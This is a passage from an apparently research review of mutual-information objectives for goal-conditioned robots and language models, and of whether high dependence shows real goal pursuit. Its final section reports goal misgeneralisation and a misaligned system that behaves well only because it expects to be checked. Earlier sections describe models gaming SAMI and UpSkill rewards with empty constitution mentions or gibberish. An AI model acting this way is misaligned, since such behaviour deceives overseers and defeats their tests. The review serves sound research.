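The right-hand side measures how much seeing the action, in addition to the image, helps an observer guess the instruction. If the image leaves two equally likely instructions and the action shows which one was given, it is 1 bit. If the image already reveals the instruction, it is zero whatever the robot does. Its average therefore still cannot exceed H(G|S), and maximising that average can help only with scenes that leave the instruction open.

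To apply this, Lian and colleagues add 64 trainable tokens, called action queries, which summarise the input for the network that produces the movements. Each token can draw only on the tokens before it. The image always comes first. When the queries come before the instruction, they can't draw on it, so the model learns a base policy. When they come after the instruction, the model learns the full policy. The method trains both policies but uses only the full one on the robot.

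A third term in the training objective is a proxy for the log-ratio. The queries are placed before the instruction, so the model predicts the instruction from both the image and the queries. The term rewards the model for predicting the instruction better this way than from the image alone. Each update holds the image-only prediction fixed, because otherwise the model could increase the difference by making that prediction worse.

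This term does not estimate action information. In that order, the model computes the queries from the image, so by the data-processing inequality they can't contain anything about the instruction that the image lacks. With perfect predictions, the difference would average zero. The term may still help by making the queries keep image details that matter for the instruction, but that isn't the mechanism in the derivation.

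LangForce raised success on SimplerEnv from 55.2% to 66.5%. Most of the gain came from two of the four tasks, putting a carrot on a plate (50.0% to 63.8%) and putting an aubergine in a basket (54.2% to 79.2%). Adding the queries alone gave 57.5%, and training both policies without the third term gave 61.3%, so that term accounts for 5.2 of the 11.3 points. Tripling its weight lowered success to 61.6%. Lian and colleagues also trained the ordinary model to predict the instruction from the image as an extra task, which gave only 56.9%.

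Both models were trained to pick up one of four vegetables with a real robot arm, using demonstrations of all four in the same scene. LangForce succeeded in 97 of 120 trials and the ordinary model in 71. With a red block, whose colour was absent from the robot's demonstrations, LangForce succeeded in 9 of 30 trials and the ordinary model in 2. Success required both choosing the right object and grasping it properly, so these counts don't show how much of the improvement came from following instructions.

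They also measured the average loss when predicting the instruction from the image on LIBERO Goal, which was 9.47 nats per token for LangForce and 8.51 for the ordinary model. They interpret the higher loss as a sign that LangForce preserves the ambiguity of the scene. This is hard to accept, because H(G|S), the entropy of the instruction given the image, depends on the dataset and not the model. With ten instructions, it is at most 2.3 nats for a whole instruction, so both figures mostly reflect how badly the models predict the text.

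Lian and colleagues see better data as the long-term solution and recommend recording more scenes in which several tasks are possible. This raises H(G|S) itself, and therefore the most an imitator can gain by using instructions.

### Learning to move before learning to follow instructions

Xu and colleagues keep the data and change the order of training. Their method, BayesVLA, uses the same rule in the form

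π(a|s,g) ∝ p(a|s) p(g|s,a)

The first factor covers what a robot could sensibly do in this scene, and the second picks out what fits the instruction. For grasping, an existing model proposes many grasps from the image, and a small network scores them against the instruction. For the movements that follow, a network is first trained without instructions. Most of it is then frozen, and added layers that take in the instruction are trained.

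They argue that by the end of the first stage the agent has learned all it can from the images, so it can improve in the second stage only by using the instruction. The gain in the second stage is still at most ε, however, and the argument relies on the assumption that the agent has nothing more to learn from the images.

*APT* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a successor by many of the same researchers, attributes part of the problem to the network that produces the movements. This network normally starts from random weights and learns everything from data in which instructions hardly matter. APT first trains it on images and actions alone, then adds the instructions and trains the whole network together, without freezing the first part.

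They tested APT on LIBERO-PRO, which alters the original LIBERO tasks so that repeating a memorised movement fails. In one kind of test, objects swap places while the instruction stays the same. In the other, the instruction names a different object in the same scene. The table compares results averaged over the four parts of LIBERO for APT, LangForce and π0.5, a general robot model from the company Physical Intelligence.

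| Model | Objects swap places | Instruction names another object | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 21% | 1% | 11% |
| LangForce | 7% | 21% | 14% |
| APT | 27% | 28% | 27% |

π0.5 succeeds about 97% of the time on the original tasks but only 1% when the instruction changes, so a high score on familiar tasks is little evidence of instruction following. LangForce does better than π0.5 when the instruction changes but worse when the objects move. Xu and colleagues suggest that it relies so heavily on the instruction that it underuses its visual input. APT avoids this trade-off but still fails almost three-quarters of the time.

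The best evidence for APT's order of training is a comparison using one network design on a simulated pick-and-place benchmark. The network succeeded with unfamiliar objects 84% of the time when it learned movements before instructions, and 56% when it learned both together from the start. BayesVLA's advantage over π0.5 on the same benchmark is less certain. The BayesVLA paper reported 56% success with unfamiliar objects, against 38% for π0.5, but π0.5 reached 70% in the later APT tests.

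### Instructions about how to do a task

An instruction can also describe how to do a task, as in "grasp the carrot by its green end". *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) calls these how-level instructions. In most robot datasets, the instruction only names the task and stays the same from start to finish, so these datasets contain no how-level instructions for a model to learn from.

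They tested five models on SimplerEnv, including LangForce. Whenever a model failed, another AI model watched the video and wrote a correction of a sentence or two. The researchers then reran the episode from the same starting position in three ways:

- with no correction but a new random seed, so that chance could change the result;
- with the correction added to the instruction and the original seed;
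- with an inverted correction, which gave the opposite advice, and the original seed.

For the three general-purpose models, a plain retry rescued 28.2% of failures, the correction 12.8% and the inverted correction 11.8%. For LangForce and another model designed to follow instructions better, the figures were 11.2%, 6.8% and 3.4%. The retries had an advantage because the corrected runs kept the seed that had already led to failure. Comparing the correction with the inverted correction is fairer, and that difference was not statistically significant for any of the five models.

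Park and colleagues then changed only the instructions in the training data. They split 43,771 recordings into segments and added to each segment a sentence describing how the robot was moving. For comparison, they trained the same models for just as long on the original instructions.

To see whether the robot's movements now depended on the corrections, they compared its path after a correction with its path after the inverted correction. If the corrections had no effect, the first path would lie further in the recommended direction about 50% of the time. It did so in about 53% of episodes for the comparison models and 84% for the models with the richer instructions.

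Success improved much less clearly. With the richer instructions, corrections turned 12.1% of failures into successes, up from 5.9% for the comparison models, but inverted corrections also did so more often, 9.6% of the time instead of 3.8%. Part of the improvement may therefore come from extra text no longer disrupting the models. Park and colleagues also note that success on SimplerEnv is a poor test of instruction following, because many tasks need no instruction and many failed tasks succeed on a second attempt.

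In the SIMPLER-IN benchmark, only the instruction contains the information the robot needs. For example, an invisible barrier may block one side of a carrot, and the instruction names the open side. Every model that reached the carrot passed over the barrier to get there, including those trained on the richer instructions. When the instruction specified which end of the carrot to grasp or where on a towel to place a spoon, the models trained on the richer instructions followed it in 35% and 44% of their successful episodes, where chance would give 50%.

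The added sentences mostly described directions of movement and rarely mentioned parts of an object or which side to approach from. The models had learned to respond to the kinds of advice in their training data, but not to other kinds. The study covers one type of robot in one simulator and doesn't separate the effect of changing the instruction during an episode from the effect of the new sentences' content.

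### Why distant goals teach less about the next action

The goal can also provide an imitator with little information about which action to take because it lies too far in the future. With hindsight relabelling, this information can't increase as goals become more distant, and Zhou and colleagues prove when it decreases.

Let X be a state the agent reaches soon after its action A, and Y a state it reaches later. If the agent that produced the data chose its actions from the current state alone, A can affect Y only through X. The chain rule allows two ways of adding up what X and Y reveal about the action:

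I(A;X|S) + I(A;Y|S,X) = I(A;Y|S) + I(A;X|S,Y)

The second term on the left is zero, because Y adds nothing about the action for an observer who already knows X. Rearranging gives

I(A;X|S) − I(A;Y|S) = I(A;X|S,Y) ≥ 0

The mutual information falls whenever different first actions can lead to the same later state through different intermediate states. This happens when an agent makes a mistake and corrects it, or when a task has several good solutions. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to put three objects in place, which it can do in up to six orders.

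Suppose three objects are placed one at a time, all six orders are equally common in the data, and A is the choice of the first object. If the relabelled goal is the state after one placement, it shows which object came first and so carries 1.58 bits about A. If it is the state after two placements, either placed object could have been first, so the goal carries 0.58 bits. If it is the state after all three, it carries none. An imitator trained with only the finished arrangement as its goal learns nothing about how its first choice should depend on the goal.

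Reinforcement learning has another source of guidance, because it estimates how valuable each action is for reaching a given goal. Zhou and colleagues analyse a method that imitates recorded actions but gives more weight to the valuable ones. They bound how far its target policy, π*, can be from the base policy of the data, π₀:

E[TV(π*, π₀)²] ≤ E[Δ²] / 8α² + I(A;G|S)

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies assign to the same set of actions. Δ is the gap in estimated value between the best and worst recorded actions. A smaller α means the method favours valuable actions more strongly. For plain imitation, only the last term matters. The value term lets a reinforcement learner's policy depend on the goal even when the recorded actions don't.

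The value term shrinks with distance too. Suppose reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 and each step of delay cuts it by 1%. Wasting one step lowers the reward by about 0.009 when the goal is ten steps away, but by less than 0.0001 when it is 500 steps away. Errors in the estimated values easily hide differences that small.

### Separating training distance from test distance

An agent often needs to know little about a distant goal, as in the six-room grid world. Zhou and colleagues investigate whether training on distant goals might also make an agent worse at reaching nearby ones.

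Ordinary tests can't show this, because distant goals are harder to reach in any case. Zhou and colleagues therefore used an oracle planner, a program that knows the best route and gives the policy a series of subgoals, each a fixed number of steps ahead. This let them test policies trained with goals at different distances on the same tasks, with the same nearby subgoals. The tasks came from OGBench, a set of simulated problems for agents that learn from recorded data, and mostly involved moving two, three or four cubes.

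The imitation policies performed much worse as their training goals moved further away, even though the test subgoals stayed close. Policies trained with reinforcement learning declined less, though how much less depended on the method.

Distance alone doesn't explain all the results. Policies could still do well after training on some very distant goals, as long as nearby ones remained common. Replacing some of the training goals with unrelated states from the dataset, which directly lowers the action information, hurt every method. This fits the view that performance depends on how much the goals reveal about the actions.

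Zhou and colleagues then measured how much the trained policies' chosen action changes when the goal or the state changes slightly. Policies trained on more distant goals were relatively less sensitive to the goal and more sensitive to the state, even when the goal was close. They state that this sensitivity is not an estimate of I(A;G|S). A policy that goes left for every target left of centre, and right for every other target, barely reacts to small changes in the target, but its I(A;G|S) can be a full bit.

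The proposed remedy, Sobolev bootstrapping, first trains a teacher policy on nearby goals only. A student policy then learns to reach distant goals. An existing method trains the student to copy the teacher's actions towards subgoals along the way. Sobolev bootstrapping also trains the student to react to small changes in the state as the teacher does. For example, if moving one cube changes the teacher's action and moving another doesn't, the same should be true of the student.

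| Task | Existing method | With Sobolev bootstrapping |
|---|---|---|
| Two cubes | 40% | 57% |
| Three cubes | 4% | 30% |
| Four cubes | 0% | 3% |
| Largest maze, four-legged robot | 73% | 87% |
| 4 × 4 button puzzle | 26% | 41% |

The student also became more sensitive to its goal, although the training had matched only its reactions to the state. Penalising sensitivity to the state everywhere raised success with three cubes from 4% to only 5% at best, so the teacher's example seems to matter. However, the teacher-based method reached only 15% success on a smaller 3 × 3 puzzle, where a standard reinforcement learning method reached 95%, and it almost quadrupled the training time in the most demanding environment.

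### Losing the goal through compression

Sometimes the data contain enough information about how to act on a goal, but the agent discards it before choosing an action. Many agents compress the goal into a short list of numbers, Z. This is common in hierarchical agents, where a high-level policy chooses a subgoal and passes it in compressed form to a low-level policy that chooses the actions.

*Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* gives a simple example of how compressing the goal can fail. An agent on a number line can step left or right, and its goal is one step away in one of those directions. A common approach learns the compressed goal, Z, while estimating how valuable each state is for reaching the goal. On this line the value depends only on the distance to the goal, so Z may keep the distance and drop the direction. The agent can then predict the value perfectly without knowing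 which way to step.

Because Z depends only on the state and the goal, the chain rule divides the action information into a part that survives the compression and a part that is lost:

I(A;G|S) = I(A;Z|S) + I(A;G|S,Z)

Here A is the best action for the goal. If the two goals are equally likely, there is 1 bit to preserve. A compression that keeps only the distance loses all of it, while one that keeps the signed difference between goal and state loses none. The paper calls a compression action-sufficient if the last term is zero. If it is not zero, further training cannot make a low-level policy that receives only S and Z match the best policy.

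A 4 × 4 grid with two movable cubes was small enough to calculate these quantities exactly. Across many ways of compressing the goal, success followed the loss of information about actions much more closely than the loss of information about value. The agent could often succeed with only the directions to the target, even though calculating the value also requires the distances.

The proposed solution is to train the compression together with the low-level policy, so that the compression keeps whatever helps predict the action. If the imitation loss is within ε of the lowest possible, the compression has lost at most ε of action information. This guarantee is an average over the training data, so, like imitation, it gives little weight to rare cases. In the example where only 2% of images show both a cup and a sponge, a compression that dropped the name of the object would lose just 0.02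 bits.

This change raised a hierarchical agent's success rate from 16% to 41% in the OGBench task with three cubes, and from 5% to 53% in a cube task with camera images. Passing on the uncompressed goal preserves all the action information, but the success rate with three cubes was then only 23%. The high-level policy then has to predict every detail of the subgoal, including many that don't affect the next action.

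## How has the measure been used to train language models?

A robot can learn to ignore its instructions if it can usually infer them from the scene. A language model's developers can avoid this problem by pairing the same question with several randomly chosen instructions and rewarding the model for responding differently to each. The question is then the state, the instruction is the goal input, and the whole response is one action, so the quantity to maximise is again I(A;G|S). *Self-Supervised Alignment with Mutual Information* (Fränken, Zelikman and colleagues, 2024) used written principles as the instructions. *UpSkill* (Shah, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used numbered labels that mean nothing at first, as in skill discovery.

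### How SAMI works

The method of Fränken and colleagues, SAMI, starts with a language model that writes principles, such as "be concise", along with their opposites. They call a combination of these a constitution, for example "be concise and comprehensive" or "be lengthy and comprehensive". Training then has five steps:

1. Draw a query, such as a Reddit post to summarise, and two constitutions.
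2. Have the current model write a response under each constitution.
3. Calculate how probable each response is under each constitution, according to the model in training.
4. Adjust the model so that each response becomes more probable under its own constitution than under the other, and each constitution favours its own response.
5. Repeat with responses from the newly trained model.

Suppose the model writes a short summary when told to be concise and a long one when told to be lengthy. Any particular summary has a tiny probability, so the table gives probabilities as multiples of a very small number.

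| Response | Under "be concise" | Under "be lengthy" |
|---|---|---|
| Short summary | 8 | 2 |
| Long summary | 1 | 3 |

Comparing constitutions gives a probability of 8/10 that the short summary belongs to "be concise" and 3/4 that the long one belongs to "be lengthy". This is the multiple-choice question from InfoNCE, with the model's own probabilities in place of a critic. The estimate is 0.63 bits, out of a maximum of 1 bit for two constitutions. SAMI also compares the responses within each column, where the correct ones have probabilities of 8/9 and 3/5, and averages the scores from the two comparisons.

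The score depends only on the ratios, so it can improve while the model gets worse. If the short summary's figures fell from 8 and 2 to 4 and 0.1, its score in the first comparison would rise from 80% to 98%, although the model had become half as likely to write it. Fränken and colleagues found that too much training produces "gibberish". They therefore restart from the original model in each of three rounds and make only a few updates. In most of their experiments, the final model is six updates away from the original.

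### What SAMI achieved

GPT-4 was given a constitution and two responses and judged which response followed the constitution better. The table gives Fränken and colleagues' win rates after three rounds for models released in 2023 and 2024. Mistral 7B Instruct is a version of Mistral 7B that its developers had already trained to follow instructions.

| Model and task | Against the same model before SAMI | Against Mistral 7B Instruct |
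|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, helpfulness queries | 66% | 54% |
| Mistral 7B, harmlessness queries | 77% | 57% |
| Mistral 7B, summaries | 71% | 47% |
| Mixtral 8x7B, summaries | 62% | 65% |
| Llama 3 70B, summaries, familiar principles | 68% | Not tested |
| Llama 3 70B, summaries, new principles | 67% | Not tested |

SAMI clearly improved on the original models without any human preference labels. The comparison with Mistral 7B Instruct is weaker evidence. Each test used 250 queries, so the standard error is about 3 percentage points and a win rate of 54% could easily be due to chance. Mixtral 8x7B was also slightly ahead of Mistral 7B Instruct before SAMI training.

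For the two smaller models' summaries, principles from Mistral 7B Instruct worked about as well as those from the much stronger Claude 3 Opus. The Llama model trained on fifteen principles, such as writing like a pirate or using emojis, and did about as well on five new ones. In those tests it reasoned about the principles before writing its summary. Without this step, the win rates were 60% and 63%.

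In the dialogue tasks, SAMI made responses longer, and GPT-4 tends to favour long responses. Fränken and colleagues corrected for this. They calculated separate win rates for cases where the trained model's response was longer and cases where it wasn't, and averaged the two.

### Where the principles get their meaning

Like the agent that swaps its two destinations, a model could write long summaries when told to be concise and short ones when told to be lengthy, and still score as well as one that followed its instructions. SAMI would then reinforce the mistake. The right pairing has to come from the pretrained model, which has learned from ordinary text that "concise" goes with short writing. Fränken and colleagues state that SAMI needs a model that starts with at least a weak connection between principles and appropriate behaviour.

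That connection can be too weak. In *An Exploration of Self-Supervised Mutual Information Alignment for Multi-Task Settings*, Govande (2024) first tried to train the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on its own responses, but those responses didn't provide enough signal. Govande had to use responses from the instruction-tuned version, which brought back some of the outside guidance that SAMI was meant to avoid.

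The objective also does not depend on whether the principles are good. Half the constitutions in the dialogue experiment told the model to disregard ethics and the law, and SAMI rewarded the model for making its responses to these distinctive too. In the tests, the researchers gave it the constitution that asked for helpful and harmless answers. They acknowledge that their method could help train models that follow harmful principles.

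Govande's results illustrate the difference between following a principle and writing a better response. On MT-Bench, a set of varied user requests, GPT-4 chose SAMI's responses over those of a model trained by plain imitation 58% of the time when it judged them against the principles. SAMI's win rate was about 50% when GPT-4 judged overall quality without being given the principles.

Govande also trained Mistral 7B on mathematics problems with two principles, "write in LaTeX" (a system for typesetting formulas) and "think step by step". SAMI raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, by 1.1 percentage points, while training the model to imitate responses written under the desired principles raised it by 3.2. Govande suggests that SAMI gave both principles equal weight, although only thinking step by step improves accuracy.

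### A later test with user descriptions

*Maximizing Mutual Information Between Prompt and Response Improves LLM Performance* (Nam, Li and Jaques, 2026) uses a description of the user as the goal input. For example, a request to explain random variables might come from someone with a doctorate in mathematics or from a 12-year-old. The paper's method, MIPO, has the model write one response with the right description and another with a random description or none. It then trains the model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard way of training on pairs of better and worse responses, and treats the first response as the better one.

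They compared MIPO with SAMI on three datasets. Larger language models judged each response against a reference response. The table shows the win rates averaged over the datasets.

| Model | Description in the prompt, no further training | SAMI | MIPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 77% | 89% | 89% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 79% | 90% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 47% | 66% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 63% | 71% | 72% |
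| Qwen2.5 7B | 69% | 71% | 71% |

SAMI performed well in this test, although neither method improved the largest model much. The comparison also slightly favours MIPO, because Nam and colleagues report its best result from several ways of choosing the worse response.

SAMI measures mutual information using the probabilities of the model being trained, whereas MIPO uses those of the original model. Nam and colleagues argue that using the original model is safer, because a model in training could raise its score by shifting its own probabilities without really changing what it writes. A reinforcement learning method that rewarded mutual information under the model in training did worse than MIPO on every dataset. But SAMI also uses the model in training and almost matched MIPO, so that choice can't fully explain the reinforcement learning method's worse results.

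They also tried using random letters and digits as the worse responses. These are very easy to distinguish from real ones, but the gains were smaller. A model seems to learn more from contrasts between plausible responses.

### How UpSkill works

UpSkill is meant for problems with checkable answers, where a user can make several attempts and needs only one to succeed. Training a model for correctness alone often makes its attempts more alike, so extra attempts add little. Shah and colleagues put a label such as "Strategy 3" before the question, with the number drawn at random from 1 to 5. The model earns a reward for a correct answer, plus a multiple of

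Σₜ log [ π(yₜ | sₜ, z) / π₀(yₜ | sₜ) ]

Here z is the label, sₜ is the question and the response so far, and yₜ is the next token (a word or part of a word). The base policy, π₀, is the average over all five labels. To use the trained model, a person runs it once with each label.

Shah and colleagues describe this sum as an estimate of mutual information, but it can be far too high because the base policy, as in the grid experiments by Strouse and colleagues, does not account for what earlier steps have already revealed. With five labels, the mutual information cannot exceed log 5, or 1.61 nats, yet the average reward in two of the training runs was 8.05, five times that maximum. The reward therefore encourages the model to keep signalling its label throughout the response.

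### Why different strategies can help

The measure of success is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving a problem on each of two independent attempts. Its pass@2 is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5, or 75%. If it instead tries one strategy that succeeds 90% of the time and another that succeeds 10% of the time, the average is still 50%, but pass@2 rises to 1 − 0.1 × 0.9, or 91%. The user gets this gain without needing to know which strategy suits the problem.

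Shah and colleagues prove a link between this improvement and the mutual information I between label and response. If F is the share of the original model's pass@k failures that the strategies eliminate, then

1 − exp(−C₁η²I²) ≤ F ≤ 1 − exp(−C₂I)

C₁ depends on k, and C₂ depends on k and the success rate of the best strategy. The upper bound assumes that the strategies, averaged together, produce the same responses as the original model. Under that assumption, the strategies can't improve pass@k if the labels make no difference to the responses.

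The lower bound also assumes that a strategy's success rate differs from the original model's by at least η times the distance between their responses. The bound depends heavily on this assumption, because a model could answer in Spanish under one label and in Chinese under another, equally well in both, and have high mutual information without performing any better. The main experiments also don't keep the average of the strategies close to the original model, so the bounds don't strictly apply to them.

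### What UpSkill achieved

In a small test, a model received three digits and had to combine two of them to make the third. After training with UpSkill, the model tended to use different arithmetic operations for different labels. Pass@5 was 89.7%, compared with 79.3% for training on correctness alone, but the success rate of single attempts fell from 79.3% to 39.0%. A standard penalty for moving away from the original model worked better than the mutual information reward. From the same starting point, it gave a pass@5 of 94.0% and a single-attempt success rate of 90.8%.

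The main test used 500 GSM8K problems. The table gives the success rate for one attempt and then for five (pass@5), using the run with the highest pass@5 in each condition.

| Model | Original | Trained on correctness | Trained with UpSkill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53.4%, 86.0% | 58.5%, 89.8% | 64.7%, 93.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.0%, 90.4% | 84.2%, 93.2% | 78.0%, 94.0% |
| R1-distilled Qwen 1.5B | 31.2%, 70.4% | 36.2%, 75.6% | 20.4%, 60.6% |

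The evidence for UpSkill comes mostly from Qwen2.5 7B. With five attempts per problem, UpSkill's advantage over correctness training on Llama was four problems out of 500, and single attempts succeeded much less often. The smallest model got worse. Shah and colleagues also left out runs whose training had clearly failed.

Qwen improved even when the reward didn't depend on correctness, with pass@5 reaching 91.2%. The model's low starting score makes this result hard to interpret. Nam and colleagues measured 93.5% on GSM8K for the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5 7B, with one attempt and eight worked examples in the prompt. Some of UpSkill's improvement may therefore come from presenting answers in a form the checker can read. The benefit didn't carry over to a set of programming problems, and training with ten or twenty labels didn't improve pass@k.

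### Differences that don't matter

Both methods reward differences between responses, whether or not the differences are useful. In one Qwen model, some of UpSkill's labels led the model to answer in Spanish, in Chinese or in programming syntax. Shah and colleagues also print two responses to a laundry problem that do the same three calculations, though only one uses letters for the unknown quantities. In some failed runs, the model produced a different kind of gibberish for each label, so the label was easy to recognise from the answer even though the answer was useless.

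Researchers tried to encourage differences in meaning by measuring mutual information between the label and a numerical summary of the response's content. The estimates were too noisy, and training often became unstable.

When its goal input is a set of written principles, a model can make its constitution recognisable by mentioning it. After SAMI training, Mistral 7B introduced a pumpkin pie recipe as "detailed and insightful", words taken from its constitution, but the recipe was hardly more detailed than the original model's. In other responses it referred to "my constitution" or "the constitution". A model could score almost the full 1 bit by starting every summary with "Here is a concise summary" or "Here is a lengthy summary", whichever matched its instructions, without changing the summary itself.

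Fränken and colleagues did not test for this separately. Their judge compared how well responses followed the constitution, so it could have penalised an empty announcement or favoured a response because of one. A direct test would be to delete any sentence that mentions the constitution or repeats its wording, then judge the responses again. For a principle such as brevity, an experimenter could count the words.

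## Does high dependence show that an agent pursues the goal?

A high score makes it tempting to conclude that an agent is trying to do what its goal input asks. That conclusion rests on five claims, and mutual information directly supports only the first:

1. The agent's behaviour carries a lot of information about its goal input.
2. The goal input influences the behaviour.
3. The behaviour brings about what the goal input names.
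4. The agent behaves this way because it brings that result about, and would use other means if circumstances changed.
5. The agent would go on doing so even if the result led to nothing else it wanted.

If the experimenter draws the goals at random, the second claim follows from the first. The other three don't follow, however high the score. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) describes having a goal as a mental state that steers behaviour towards whatever is likely to achieve the goal and away from whatever isn't. Whether an agent pursues a goal therefore depends partly on what it would do in circumstances it hasn't yet met, but mutual information is an average over the tested circumstances.

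### An agent that never reaches its goal

Suppose a fourth agent joins the three in the four-room building and always enters the room after the goal room, with room 1 following room 4. An observer who sees it enter room 3 knows that the goal was room 2, so its outcome information is the full 2 bits. The agent that enters the goal room 70% of the time has only 0.64 bits. The fourth agent, which always fails, therefore has the same mutual information as an agent that always succeeds, and far more than one that usually succeeds.

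There are 24 ways to pair four goals with four different rooms, and an agent that reliably follows any one of them scores 2 bits. The agent always goes to the goal room under only one of these pairings, and it never goes there under nine of them.

The next-room agent's success rate shows that it does not go to the room its user specified, but it may still be pursuing a goal. If it finds its way round obstacles to room 3 whenever the specified goal is room 2, it is natural to say that it has a different goal from the one specified.

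### Four other agents

Other agents fail at different steps of the argument, and exposing them takes different evidence.

Suppose a robot flashes its light once when its goal is room 1, twice when its goal is room 2 and so on, but always enters room 1. Its sequence information is 2 bits, but it reaches the goal only 25% of the time. If the experimenter records only which room the robot enters, the outcome information is zero, which reveals that the robot isn't pursuing the goal. But if the outcome is recorded as a final camera image that shows how many times the light flashed, the outcome information is 2 bits. The static skills in skill discovery are often recognisable for reasons as trivial as these flashes.

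Another agent has memorised four routes, one for each goal input, and replays them without looking where it is going. In the familiar building it scores 2 bits and always succeeds. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) notes that reinforcement learning tends to produce such memorised action sequences when the training environment isn't varied enough.

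The experimenter can expose this agent by blocking the usual way to room 3 and leaving a longer way open. The agent walks up to the barrier and stays there, so its success rate drops to 75%. Its outcome information is still 2 bits, because it ends up at the barrier only when the goal is room 3. An agent that took the longer way would also score 2 bits, so the experimenter has to compare success rates to tell the two agents apart.

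Biologists and philosophers have long used tests of this kind. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) describes two marks of goal-directedness that the philosopher Ernest Nagel proposed, plasticity and persistence. Plasticity means reaching the same end by different paths and from different starting points. Persistence means adjusting to stay on course when something interferes.

Passing one such test doesn't prove that an agent pursues the goal. Portia spiders make long detours around obstacles while hunting, even when this takes their prey out of sight, and they seem to survey the ground before setting off. Okasha reports experiments in which the spiders turned out to be following a simple rule based on horizontal lines in their field of view. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*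 that an agent may also fail consistently because it lacks the ability rather than the goal. Before blocking a route, the experimenter should therefore check that the agent can find its way round barriers at all.

A third agent follows some feature that always matched the goal during training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this goal misgeneralisation and describes it as drawing incorrect general lessons from training data. In a clear example, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze, then gave it mazes containing a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem in 89% of the 102 trials where it could get there without crossing the red line.

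During training, the agent's destination depended strongly on where the line was. But the line was also the yellow object, so the destination carried exactly as much information about the yellow object's position as about the line's. No calculation on the training data could have shown which of the two the agent was following.

The same thing could happen in the four rooms. Suppose each room's door had its own colour throughout training, and the agent learned to find each room by that colour, such as red for room 3. With the doors in their original colours, it scores 2 bits and always succeeds. If someone repaints the doors so that each colour moves to the next room, it behaves like the next-room agent and still scores 2 bits but never succeeds. If the colours are shuffled at random before every episode, it scores 0 bits and succeeds 25% of the time.

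The best-known example of goal misgeneralisation comes from CoinRun, a video game in which Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels that always had a coin at the right-hand end. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level. This case is less relevant to mutual information because the coin's position never varied in training, so the agent's behaviour could carry no information about it. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect it wherever it was.

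A success rate also has to be compared with a baseline. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent collected the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent collected it in 55.50%. So the 59.13% is weak evidence that the standard agent was even partly pursuing the coin, and the small difference could come from being better at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level the standard agent jumped against the right-hand wall forever, with the coin in plain view behind it.

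Exposing an agent like this requires environments where pursuing the intended goal and following the feature lead to different behaviour. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls these distinguishing levels. Its training method doesn't require knowing in advance which feature the agent might follow, but it assumes that distinguishing levels are available and that the reward in them favours the intended goal. If both lead to the same behaviour in every environment available before deployment, testing can't show which one the agent follows.

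*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that many examples of goal misgeneralisation involve very simple systems. One is an agent that Langosco and colleagues rewarded for opening chests, which kept collecting keys when it already had more than it needed. The paper argues that any current language model could explain why collecting keys and ignoring chests would be a mistake. This is a fair reply to claims that misgeneralisation will be catastrophic, but a single counterexample is enough to show that high dependence doesn't guarantee pursuit, and a model that can explain a mistake may still make it.

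Arghal and colleagues had a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, navigate to a goal square in a grid that also contained a useless key. The model reached the goal in 98.9% of runs but picked up the key in 17%, and three-quarters of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. When two routes were equally short, it took the one with the key about two-thirds of the time. The key had only a small effect on performance, but the researchers suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games, and that this sometimes competes with the goal in its prompt.

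Suppose the last agent is a robot that gets its battery charged each time it enters the goal room. It scores 2 bits, always succeeds, and finds its way round barriers because they block it from its charge. While this arrangement lasts, the robot pursues the goal, but only as a means to charging its battery. Arghal and colleagues raise a more worrying version, in which a system with misaligned goals behaves well because good behaviour is useful to it.

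An experimenter could charge the robot fully beforehand and see whether it still enters the goal room. This adapts a test that Okasha takes from the psychologist Anthony Dickinson, in which a rat learns to press a lever for a reward and the experimenter then makes the reward unattractive. If the rat keeps pressing, the behaviour is a habit. In the robot's case, if it stops entering the goal room, its obedience was a means to getting charged. If it continues, it may value entering the room for its own sake or it may be acting out of habit, so the experimenter would also have to block its route to tell which.

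This test works only if the experimenter has guessed what the agent is after and can break the link between obeying and getting it. If an agent obeys because it expects someone to check, the experimenter has to convince it that nobody is checking, which may be hard.

### What success does guarantee

High outcome information doesn't guarantee success, but, as Modirshanechi and colleagues proved, reliable success does guarantee high outcome information. The reason is Fano's inequality, named after the information theorist Robert Fano. Suppose there are N equally likely goal rooms, and the agent always enters exactly one of them and succeeds with probability J. An observer who sees the room can work out the goal in two stages:

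1. Ask whether the agent succeeded. The answer settles at most h(J) bits, the entropy of a yes-or-no variable with probability J.
2. If it succeeded, the room it entered is the goal, and no uncertainty remains. If it failed, the goal is one of the other N − 1 rooms, which leaves at most log₂(N − 1) bits.

Failure has probability 1 − J, so

H(G|O) ≤ h(J) + (1 − J) log₂(N − 1)

Subtracting this from H(G), which is log₂ N, gives their lower bound on outcome information.

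With four rooms, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time must have at least 1.37 bits of outcome information, and one that succeeds 99% of the time must have at least 1.90. If the agent can also end up outside the rooms, the bound still holds as long as the agent succeeds at least as often as it would by chance.

The goals must be mutually exclusive, because the second stage assumes that the outcome of a successful episode fits only one goal. Suppose the possible instructions are "enter a room in the north wing", "enter a room with a window" and "enter an odd-numbered room", and room 1 fits all three. An agent that always goes to room 1 succeeds every time, even though the mutual information between its instructions and its behaviour is 0 bits.

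The inequality doesn't let us infer success from mutual information. In the four-room example, an agent with 2 bits of mutual information can have a success rate of 0%, 25%, 50% or 100%, depending on how many of the four goals it pairs with the right room.

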